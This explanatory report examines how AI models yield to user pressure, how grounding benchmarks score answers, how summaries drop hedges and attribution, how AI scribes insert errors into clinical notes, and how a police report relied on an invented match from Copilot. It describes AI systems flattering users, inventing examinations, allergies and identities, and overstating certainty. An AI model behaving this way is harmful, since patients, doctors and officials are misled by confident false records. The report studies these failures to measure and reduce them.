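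Schuster and colleagues found a similar weakness when they showed models the same table twice. Conversation may make it worse because the model's own replies stay in the context, so once it has agreed, its next prediction has to continue from that agreement. This explanation fits the finding that when the researchers presented the models' earlier false answers in a fresh conversation, four of the seven corrected every one, though some models had made few errors to correct. A user who suspects that a long conversation has gone wrong can also present the model's earlier answers in a new one.

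All seven models are now old, and the large difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 suggests that developers can mostly train this problem away. The senior researcher, Marvin Slepian, is more pessimistic. He told Kelley that the study had spanned three years and that the models still had the same faults.

Raw counts of changed answers can exaggerate the harm from pressure. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four AI systems answered 237 questions from a Chinese nursing exam and then faced three rounds of challenges. GPT-4o changed 41 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 18 wrong ones. But the published totals imply that it began with 166 right answers and 71 wrong ones, so it lost about a quarter of its right answers and corrected about a quarter of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell because it started with more right answers than wrong ones. DeepSeek V3 responded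 better to the challenges, losing 20% of its right answers and correcting 38% of its wrong ones.

### How a grounding benchmark scores an answer

Models lose points on sycophancy tests for yielding to a user who is wrong, but they gain points on grounding tests for keeping to a document that may also be wrong.

FACTS Grounding is Google's benchmark (standard test) for answers based on documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its current version. Each test item has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as answering a question or writing a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, law, medicine, retail and technology.

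Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer. An answer fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt. The judges also fail answers that are too vague to help, since a model could otherwise score well with answers that contain almost no information. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3" would fail as an answer to why revenue fell. The final score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

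In the results published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 69% and 70%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Newer models did not always score higher, since GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, far below GPT-5. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models.

The judges make many mistakes, so these scores don't mean that a quarter of the best model's answers contained an unsupported claim. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The reported accuracy figures imply that the human raters considered 252 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly failed 42 of the grounded answers and passed 35 of the ungrounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, wrongly failing 69 and passing 22. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with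 the human raters more often than either. If the judges make mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may already be near the maximum.

The benchmark also doesn't check whether the document is true, and better judges would not fix that. At the benchmark's launch, Google DeepMind (2024) described an answer as factually accurate if the document fully supported it. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for article summaries, and it doesn't check whether the articles are true either.

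A useful warning could lower the score. Suppose a document gives a dose ten times too high, and the model reports the dose but adds that it exceeds the usual maximum. Nothing in the document supports the warning, so a strict judge would fail the answer. The prompt forbids outside knowledge, so this is fair as a test of whether the model follows instructions. But training a model to raise this score may also teach it to leave out such warnings.

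The benchmark is a poor test of sycophancy too. The judges accept support from anywhere in the prompt, including the user's request, so an answer that repeated a user's false statement might pass.

A developer could do well on both kinds of test by training a model to give documents more weight than users, and Li and colleagues measured a shift in that direction after instruction training. Such a model would follow the hospital letter even when the doctor who has treated the patient for years disagrees with it.

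### When a model should keep to its document

Much office work depends on private facts, such as the notice period in a contract, and a model that replaces one with a typical value is making it up. The same problem arises with recent facts, as when a model whose training text ends before an election may "correct" a document that names the winner. In Full Fact's trial, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, which looks like an error of this kind.

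Strict adherence also matters when the document is wrong. A lawyer who asks for a summary of an opponent's filing needs it to include the false claims, because the lawyer has to rebut them. If a model changed penicillin to codeine in the allergy summary without saying so, it would misreport the letter even if the guess was right, and nobody would learn that the hospital's record needed correcting.

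A model has the strongest reason to dispute a document when the claim concerns general knowledge and somebody may act on it. For example, it has read a great deal about the safe dose of a common drug, and what it learned is probably more reliable than a figure typed by a tired clerk. The false advice that doctors planted in discharge notes was this kind of claim. The person asking for a summary may be the last one to look at the document before a patient takes the drug.

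Most of the disagreement goes away if the model separates reporting a claim from endorsing it. The lawyer and the doctor both need to know what the document says, and neither benefits when the model presents it as established fact. It is still unclear how often the model should interrupt with a warning, since a doctor would stop reading the warnings if most of them were false alarms.

### Reporting the claim and flagging the conflict

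For the penicillin letter, a good summary might say, "The letter lists a penicillin allergy. You say she has taken penicillin without trouble, so please check this with her before updating the record." This separates the letter's claim from the doctor's, explains why they conflict, and names the person who can settle it. It should pass a grounding test, since both claims are in the prompt. So should a summary that points out a contradiction within a document, such as a penicillin allergy on page one and a course of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, on page three. Only a warning from the model's own knowledge conflicts with a document-only rule, and developers could allow for such warnings by asking for them in a separate note.

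Chen and colleagues had a category for answers that fulfilled a request and also explained its flaw. Such an answer is usually right when the user asks for a summary. It works less well for a persuasive letter to patients, because the user can send the letter without the explanation.

False claims can spread even when nobody removes the cautious wording around them. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) followed false claims as models reused generated text. The claims survived in full more often even as the models explicitly endorsed them less, partly because the models repeated them in hedged or attributed language. The next reader of "The letter lists a penicillin allergy" may remember only the allergy. A flag that includes the contrary evidence at least gives that reader something to check.

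Neither kind of test described here measures this skill. A suitable test would include some documents with planted errors and some without, and would score three things separately: whether the answer reports what the document says, whether it identifies the error, and how often it reports an error in a clean document.

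## Summaries that drop the qualifications of their sources

Cutting qualifications makes a summary sound more certain than its source, even if the summary contains no invented facts. A summary has to be shorter than its source, and phrases such as "in this trial", "may" and "according to the landlord" look easy to cut because the main point survives without them. For example, a summary might shorten "The letter lists a penicillin allergy" to "Allergic to penicillin". The letter supports the shorter version, but the next reader cannot tell where the claim came from.

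### Three ways to broaden a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often summaries of scientific findings drop qualifications. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Llama, Claude and DeepSeek. Most summarized one of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. The researchers recorded whether each original and each summary made any of three kinds of broad claim.

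A summary can drop qualifications by using a *generic*, a statement about a whole category of people or things that doesn't say how many it applies to. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease, leaving out the weekly doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

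A summary can also drop a qualification by changing the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The change turns a finding about the people in the trial into a claim about anyone who drinks coffee.

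Models also turned descriptions into advice. One abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2 wrote that these communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, and some may be. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until it changes the meaning of the research. A reader who asked only for a summary can't tell which claims the model broadened.

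### How often models did it

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, for each of three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
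| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The researchers calculated the rate of overgeneralisation by subtracting the 20 abstracts that already made broad claims. The rate ran from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The Claude models did best, and the researchers found no significant difference between the Claude summaries and the originals. This is weak evidence that there was no difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts.

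Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad claims more likely in every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this resembles how people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt may have produced longer summaries. A summary counted if it contained even one broad claim, so longer summaries would have had more chances to count.

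The rates are also a poor guide to how serious the changes were. In the detailed results for the four older models, exactly as many summaries moved from past to present tense as overgeneralised, under every prompt. The headline measure therefore closely tracks changes of tense, some of which are slight. For example, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated".

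The evidence that models add advice is even weaker. When given a plain request, the older models turned a description into advice in 19 of 800 summaries and advice into a description in 30.

### Whether people do the same

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes new research for doctors. Broad claims were about as common in the experts' summaries as in the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

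The paper and Live Science both describe this as about five times more likely, but a ratio of odds overstates how much more likely a common event is. For example, the odds of a broad claim were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's summaries as for the original abstracts, while the share containing one was about four and a half times as high. The comparison with experts covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, leaving out the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts.

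*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because an expert writing for other doctors has less reason to exaggerate than a university press office. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings as they pass them from one outlet to another.

Belem and colleagues also compared news sentences written by people with the scientific findings behind them, and 23.9% expressed a different level of certainty from the finding. When five models rewrote the same findings in the style of *The New York Times*, between 44% and 75% of their sentences did. This is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have had other information or aims, but it suggests that the models were doing more than copying the average habits of science journalism.

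Other research is more favorable to models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them, though it questions some of the methods. Both sets of results can be right, because a check for invented facts may miss the removal of a qualifier such as "may".

### Measurements of newer models

The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are all old now. Belem and colleagues tested newer ones on a related question, whether a rewritten sentence expresses the same certainty as the original. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray. A small model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote this to say that the disease caused the finding.

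The researchers showed GPT-5.4-mini each pair of sentences in both orders, without saying which was the original, and asked it to choose the one that sounded more certain. They compared its choices with those of 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. The model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable judge, but the exact percentages should be treated as approximate.

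The table shows how often the largest model tested from each of three companies changed the certainty of a sentence.

| Model | Science news: surer | Science news: less sure | Radiology: surer | Radiology: less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models strengthened the claims in radiology sentences more often than they weakened them. On science news, GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often, which is also a fault because a well-supported finding should sound well supported. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed fewer news sentences than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

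These tests used single sentences. In summaries of 500 academic abstracts, five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This result is the closest to ordinary use, although the researchers have not validated the judge as thoroughly for whole documents as for single sentences. Repeated rewriting can add to the effect.

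Telling a model what to preserve works better than asking it to be accurate. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty the same. Together these instructions cut the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to sound more certain, but many sentences still became either more certain or less certain than the originals.

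The two studies reached different results on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, which lowered the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. Both results may be right, since the two groups measured different properties in different models, but setting the temperature to zero is not a dependable fix.

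Nobody has established why models drop qualifications. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with and found no meaningful link. Training is another possible cause, because the people who grade answers may prefer confident ones. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated broad scientific claims more highly than either scientists or the public did. ChatGPT-5 preferred broad wording for reporting science, while the people surveyed disliked it.

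### When the speaker disappears

A summary can also omit who made a claim. "The landlord alleges that the tenant stopped paying rent in March" becomes "The tenant stopped paying rent in March." Someone who reads only the summary doesn't know that the claim comes from one side of a dispute, or that the landlord is the person to ask for bank records. The reader also can't apply the odds rule for weighing a source, because that requires knowing how reliable the source is. If a second document repeats the claim, the reader may count it as independent confirmation even though both came from the landlord.

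The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions.

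At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and a significant sourcing problem appeared in 31%. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants. The request to use a particular broadcaster may have contributed, since Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster but gave no link or linked to a different source.

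The closest measure of how often answers drop a qualification such as "the landlord alleges" is the share that seriously confused opinion with fact, which was 6%. The 31% is a poor measure because it includes answers with no links, invented links and links to irrelevant pages.

Some of those cases match the landlord example closely. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot said they were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. That was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on an interview with a politician and stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history".

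Assistants also credited claims to the wrong speaker. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, but ZDF was quoting a researcher at Imperial College London. An answer like this looks properly attributed, so readers have less reason to check it.

Dropping a qualification can also weaken a claim. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

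The broadcasters have a stake in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists may have been strict, but the published examples are specific enough for others to check.

The BBC's own results suggest some improvement. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. These figures come from a few hundred answers, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between the rounds.

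No one seems to have published a full repeat of the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July. NPR ran a different kind of test in 2026, of whether chatbots rejected false stories. The assistants have changed a great deal since the study, so its percentages aren't a reliable guide to current rates.

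When a summary omits who made a claim, readers can find out from a link if it leads to the right page and they open it. Most readers probably don't open links. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

### What a summary needs to keep

If somebody may act on a claim, its summary should keep who made it, how sure they were, and what evidence they had. This need not take much space. The sentence "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes" is two words longer than Llama's version.

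A summary that kept every hedge would be nearly as long as its source, so it has to cut some. It can usually drop "we believe" before an undisputed fact, but not "possibly" before a diagnosis. Hedges in speech are especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese medical videos and found that they dropped conversational hedges. Formal hedges became slightly more common, but not enough to offset the loss. This matters in a medical consultation, where a remark the patient later takes back can end up in the notes as a fact.

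Some of this checking can be automated. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a list of questions for a model that grades summaries, such as whether the summary leaves out words like "may" and "suggests", whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact, and whether it credits claims to the same people and studies as the source. Answering them requires the source text, so the check has to happen while the source is still available. A reader who sees only "The tenant stopped paying rent in March" can't tell that the claim came from the landlord.

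## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

An *AI scribe* is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the summary for the patient's record, where other staff may rely on it for years. The health service in England uses 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Health services want scribes because they save time. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) cites a study of nine NHS services in London, in which scribes shortened appointments and let services see more patients. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British family doctors, 80% of scribe users said they spent less time on documentation.

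### From speech to signature

An AI scribe is a short pipeline. A microphone records the conversation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, often under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Many products then use the note to draft letters or suggest diagnosis codes.

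Errors can enter at every step. The microphone may miss a word, and speech recognition may mishear one, especially if the speaker has an unfamiliar accent or a speech disorder. The language model may misinterpret the transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives the example of a patient's hypothetical remark being recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. The doctor may then sign the note without noticing the error. Even a perfect scribe would copy a dose that the patient had misremembered, so the note would be grounded in the conversation but factually inaccurate.

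It can be hard to tell afterwards which step failed. In one English case that Stanciuc describes, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning the patient did not have a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Speech recognition could have missed the word, or the language model could have left it out.

### What three scribes got wrong

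In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Actors played the patients in 57 British consultations, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of those 5,898 against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, representing roughly 265 distinct errors once duplicates were combined. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one error.

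That percentage depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations with actors but under 20% for the ones the researchers wrote.

Scribes B and C listened to recordings, but Scribe A received written transcripts and so could not mishear anything. Confirmed errors still appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, so the writing step alone causes many errors. The rates for B and C were 40.4% and 42.3%. Mishearing may explain the difference, but the scribes are different products, so the comparison can't show that it does.

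The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. Scribe B recorded half the correct dose of paracetamol, and Scribe C recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The table gives examples of other errors, in which scribes recorded uncertain or provisional statements as definite.

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| On the telephone, the doctor said they could not examine the patient | A physical examination section describing the rash |
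| The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead | "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a type of splint) |
| The patient's name was inaudible | The patient's name was "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| The patient still had to book a heart tracing | The clinic had done the tracing that day |
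| The pain "started yesterday" | The pain began "mid-morning on August 9, 2026" |

The false aspirin allergy may be the most dangerous of these, because doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks. Like the false penicillin allergy in the hospital letter, it would carry over into any faithful summary.

### Why the next reader believes the note

Doctors put what the patient reports under "history" and what they observe themselves under "examination". If a scribe moves a patient's telephone description of a rash from history to examination, it reads as the doctor's own observation. A specialist who reads the note would reasonably give it more weight than a patient's description, and might decide that another examination was unnecessary.

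Scribes B and C made this mistake in ten consultations. The researchers don't know how many of the others also took place remotely, so they can't calculate a rate. The same thing happens in real practice. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are 'frequent'* describes an Australian webinar where a doctor reported that a scribe had made up a whole neurological examination.

"Thumb spica applied" looks reliable for a different reason. It plainly states that the treatment was completed, with no sign that the doctor had changed their mind. A simple check for invented content could also miss the error, because the doctor mentioned a thumb spica before saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". All the confirmed errors of this kind came from one consultation. Two of the three products made the mistake, so it is not limited to one scribe, but the study doesn't show how common it is.

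Invented identities matter because staff use a patient's name and sex to check that they have the right record. In one note, a patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". The name "Gemzar" in another might make a reader suspicious, but an ordinary wrong name would not. Precise dates may also escape suspicion because a reader may take them as a sign of careful note-taking.

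In every confirmed identity error, the scribe supplied a specific detail where it could have written "inaudible" or "not stated". One likely reason is that finished medical notes almost always include a name and a sex, so a model trained to predict text tends to supply them. But Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes marked a gap correctly, so they can't say how strong the tendency is.

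The next reader may even be the doctor who signed the note. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* mentions clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next appointment. A doctor who approves a note without having to recall the consultation and type it up may have no memory to check a false sentence against.

### What a patient record would change

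The scribes in this study had no access to patient records. Many hospitals connect their scribe to the record, which can supply the patient's name and sex, and a scribe in clinical use also has the appointment date. When Fox and colleagues excluded all invented identities and dates from the error count, the share of notes with a confirmed error fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The lower figure is not a forecast for a scribe connected to the patient's record either. The record could also prevent some medication errors, since it lists what the patient already takes, but it could add new ones if it is out of date and the patient says something different. Nobody tested whether the scribes would follow the record or the patient in that case.

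### How the instruction changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, again using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

The strict instruction was to reject a possible error whenever the model could defend doing so or was unsure. The lenient one was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model confirmed 9.3% of possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

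| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The errors are still not just a matter of taste, because the lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more. The strict count covers errors that are very hard to explain away, and the lenient count covers corrections that a careful doctor would want to make. A regulator deciding whether a product is dangerous might prefer the strict count, and a clinic estimating how much editing to expect might prefer the lenient one. The 79.0% is also somewhat unreliable, because Claude Opus 5 had proposed these errors and rated them important, so it was partly agreeing with its own earlier work.

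More troubling is that GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, the other strict reviewer, although both had the same instruction and the same notes. The study's headline figure of errors in about one note in three could have been more than one in two with a different reviewing model.

The reviewing standard also affects which kinds of error appear common. Under strict review, the panel confirmed 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against the transcript. It confirmed only 4.5% of the possible cases where a note recorded a plan as already done, and 6.1% of the possible omissions, because both involve more judgement. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The scribes and consultations also differed, but Fox and colleagues argue convincingly that the review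 method accounts for much of the gap.

Fox and colleagues cite a company's team that found the same dependence. The team flagged 35.2% of notes, but only 9.1% of the same notes when it counted a doctor's reasonable inferences as supported.

The unit of counting matters as well. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study from the scribe company Tortus AI, 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in model-written notes. That sounds far better than 31.3% of notes. But if a note has 30 sentences and errors fall independently, the chance of at least one is

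1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the real share would be lower, but the two studies are much closer than their headline numbers suggest.

### How far to trust the study

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed. Fox, the lead author and a physician, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors. An independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

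These checks are weaker than they look. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, and they accepted as genuine all 13 possible errors that the panel had rejected. The strict panel may be discarding many real errors, which would make 31.3% too low, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error they are shown. Including some deliberately false error reports would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

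Fox and his co-authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they published their instructions, findings and code. But they did not name the scribes or publish the notes, so other researchers can repeat the method but can't check the results for these three products.

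### Whether people write better notes

An error rate of one note in three is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors' own notes contain errors. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, and the evidence from other studies is limited.

The most direct comparison they cite comes from Palm and colleagues, who all had ties to the company whose scribe they tested. Reviewers gave each note a single yes-or-no rating for invented content, and found some in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same appointments. Since the rate was 20% even for doctors, the reviewers may have counted details that most readers would accept. The gap between the two figures is therefore more informative than either one alone.

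In a larger comparison, Reddy and colleagues gave five standardised cases to eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, also scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. An earlier study found almost no agreement between raters who used a version of the same scale on the same emergency department notes, but averaging over thirty raters should remove much of that noise. With only five cases, the result may still not hold for ordinary clinics, where doctors write notes in a hurry between patients.

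Doctors who use scribes are more positive. In the British survey, 55% rated a scribe's notes as better than standard ones, but 32% said they saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. A note can be fuller and better organised than a hurried human one and still name the wrong drug. The survey may also have missed doctors who disliked their scribe and stopped using it.

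A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues covered 48,349 visits with two AI scribes, but it was designed to measure doctors' experience. Fox and colleagues note that it used a survey to find errors instead of checking the notes. Its evidence on errors is therefore weaker than it could have been, because doctors can report only the errors they notice, and fluent errors are the easiest to miss.

### What patients have noticed

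Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began its research after patients complained of errors in their records. It collected 44 accounts, several from patients who had spotted mistakes their doctors had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Stanciuc cites other cases from the watchdog's warning. One note wrongly recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

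People chose whether to send in their accounts, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The cases also leave out errors that patients never saw. But at least one patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do.

Patients can catch a scribe's errors only if they know to look for them. In a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults for the watchdog, nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their doctors may not have used one. More than two-thirds of all respondents said they would be more comfortable if the clinician committed to checking the scribe's work.

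### What regulators require

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which scribes count as medical devices in Great Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, gives nine examples. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without review, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, suggests codes or drafts letters for a clinician to review. Stanciuc's statement that the MHRA has not classified scribes as devices is therefore too broad.

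Marketing can also change whether a product counts as a medical device. In one example, a scribe only summarises, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA would treat this scribe as a device, but not an identical product marketed without the claim.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* criticises this reliance on the maker's stated purpose. The college also argues that summarising is never purely clerical, because the software has to judge what is important enough to include. Fox and colleagues' results support that argument. In 22 consultations, Scribe A left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud, so the next reader would see the treatment plan without the reason for it.

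The college points out that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, to join the NHS's list of scribes. That rule did not require an independent test of a scribe's accuracy, because outside certification is compulsory only from Class IIa upwards, so losing it matters less than it might seem.

For scribes that aren't medical devices, most of the responsibility falls on hospitals and doctors. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, asks hospital boards to make sure users review and approve anything a scribe produces before relying on it for patient care. It also asks them to arrange training, incident reporting and continuing risk checks. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected that this relies on doctors to judge products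 they haven't been trained to assess.

NHS England's more detailed guidance says hospitals should complete a safety assessment, audit their notes regularly and ask suppliers for evidence of their error rates. Suppliers on the national registry certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Clinicians don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe, but official guidance says they should tell the patient at the start.

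These rules may change. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that England's health safety investigator announced an investigation in August 2026. In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

Fox and colleagues report that Australia similarly regulates a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis the doctor did not state, but not if it only transcribes. The US Food and Drug Administration was still consulting in August 2026 on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

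AI scribes can be inaccurate even when a government has recommended them. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests, based on two simulated consultations, of scribes that the provincial government had recommended. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

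NHS England sensibly asks for error rates but sets no standard method for measuring them. Judging by the 115 re-reviewed notes, one supplier could report errors in 28% of its notes and another in 97%, even if the notes were identical. To compare suppliers, buyers would need them all to use the same published method on the same consultations.

Fox and colleagues' method could serve as a starting point, since the model calls cost only about $530 for all 565 notes. But a small trial wouldn't be enough, because with 115 notes the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

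## A police intelligence report and a court order built on invented facts

When a doctor signs a note that an AI scribe drafted, the next reader treats it as the doctor's own account. Similarly, a senior officer approves a police report, and a judge signs a court order. In 2025, invented facts passed through both kinds of review. West Midlands Police, in England, told a safety panel about a football match that never took place, and a trial court in the US state of Georgia relied on two cases that do not exist.

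### How a search result became police intelligence

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group agreed with a police recommendation to keep Maccabi's supporters out. A week later, the police gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

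The table follows a letter to Parliament in which Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, explained where the claim came from (Guildford, 2026). The gold commander sets the strategy for a police operation, and the silver commander turns it into a plan.

| Date in 2025 | Who handled the claim | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Intelligence manager | Used Microsoft Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander |
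| Not given | Silver commander | Noted it in the plan for the match |
| 17 September | Intelligence manager | Presented it at the first meeting led by the gold commander |
| 23 October | Silver commander | Put it in the written report for the safety group |

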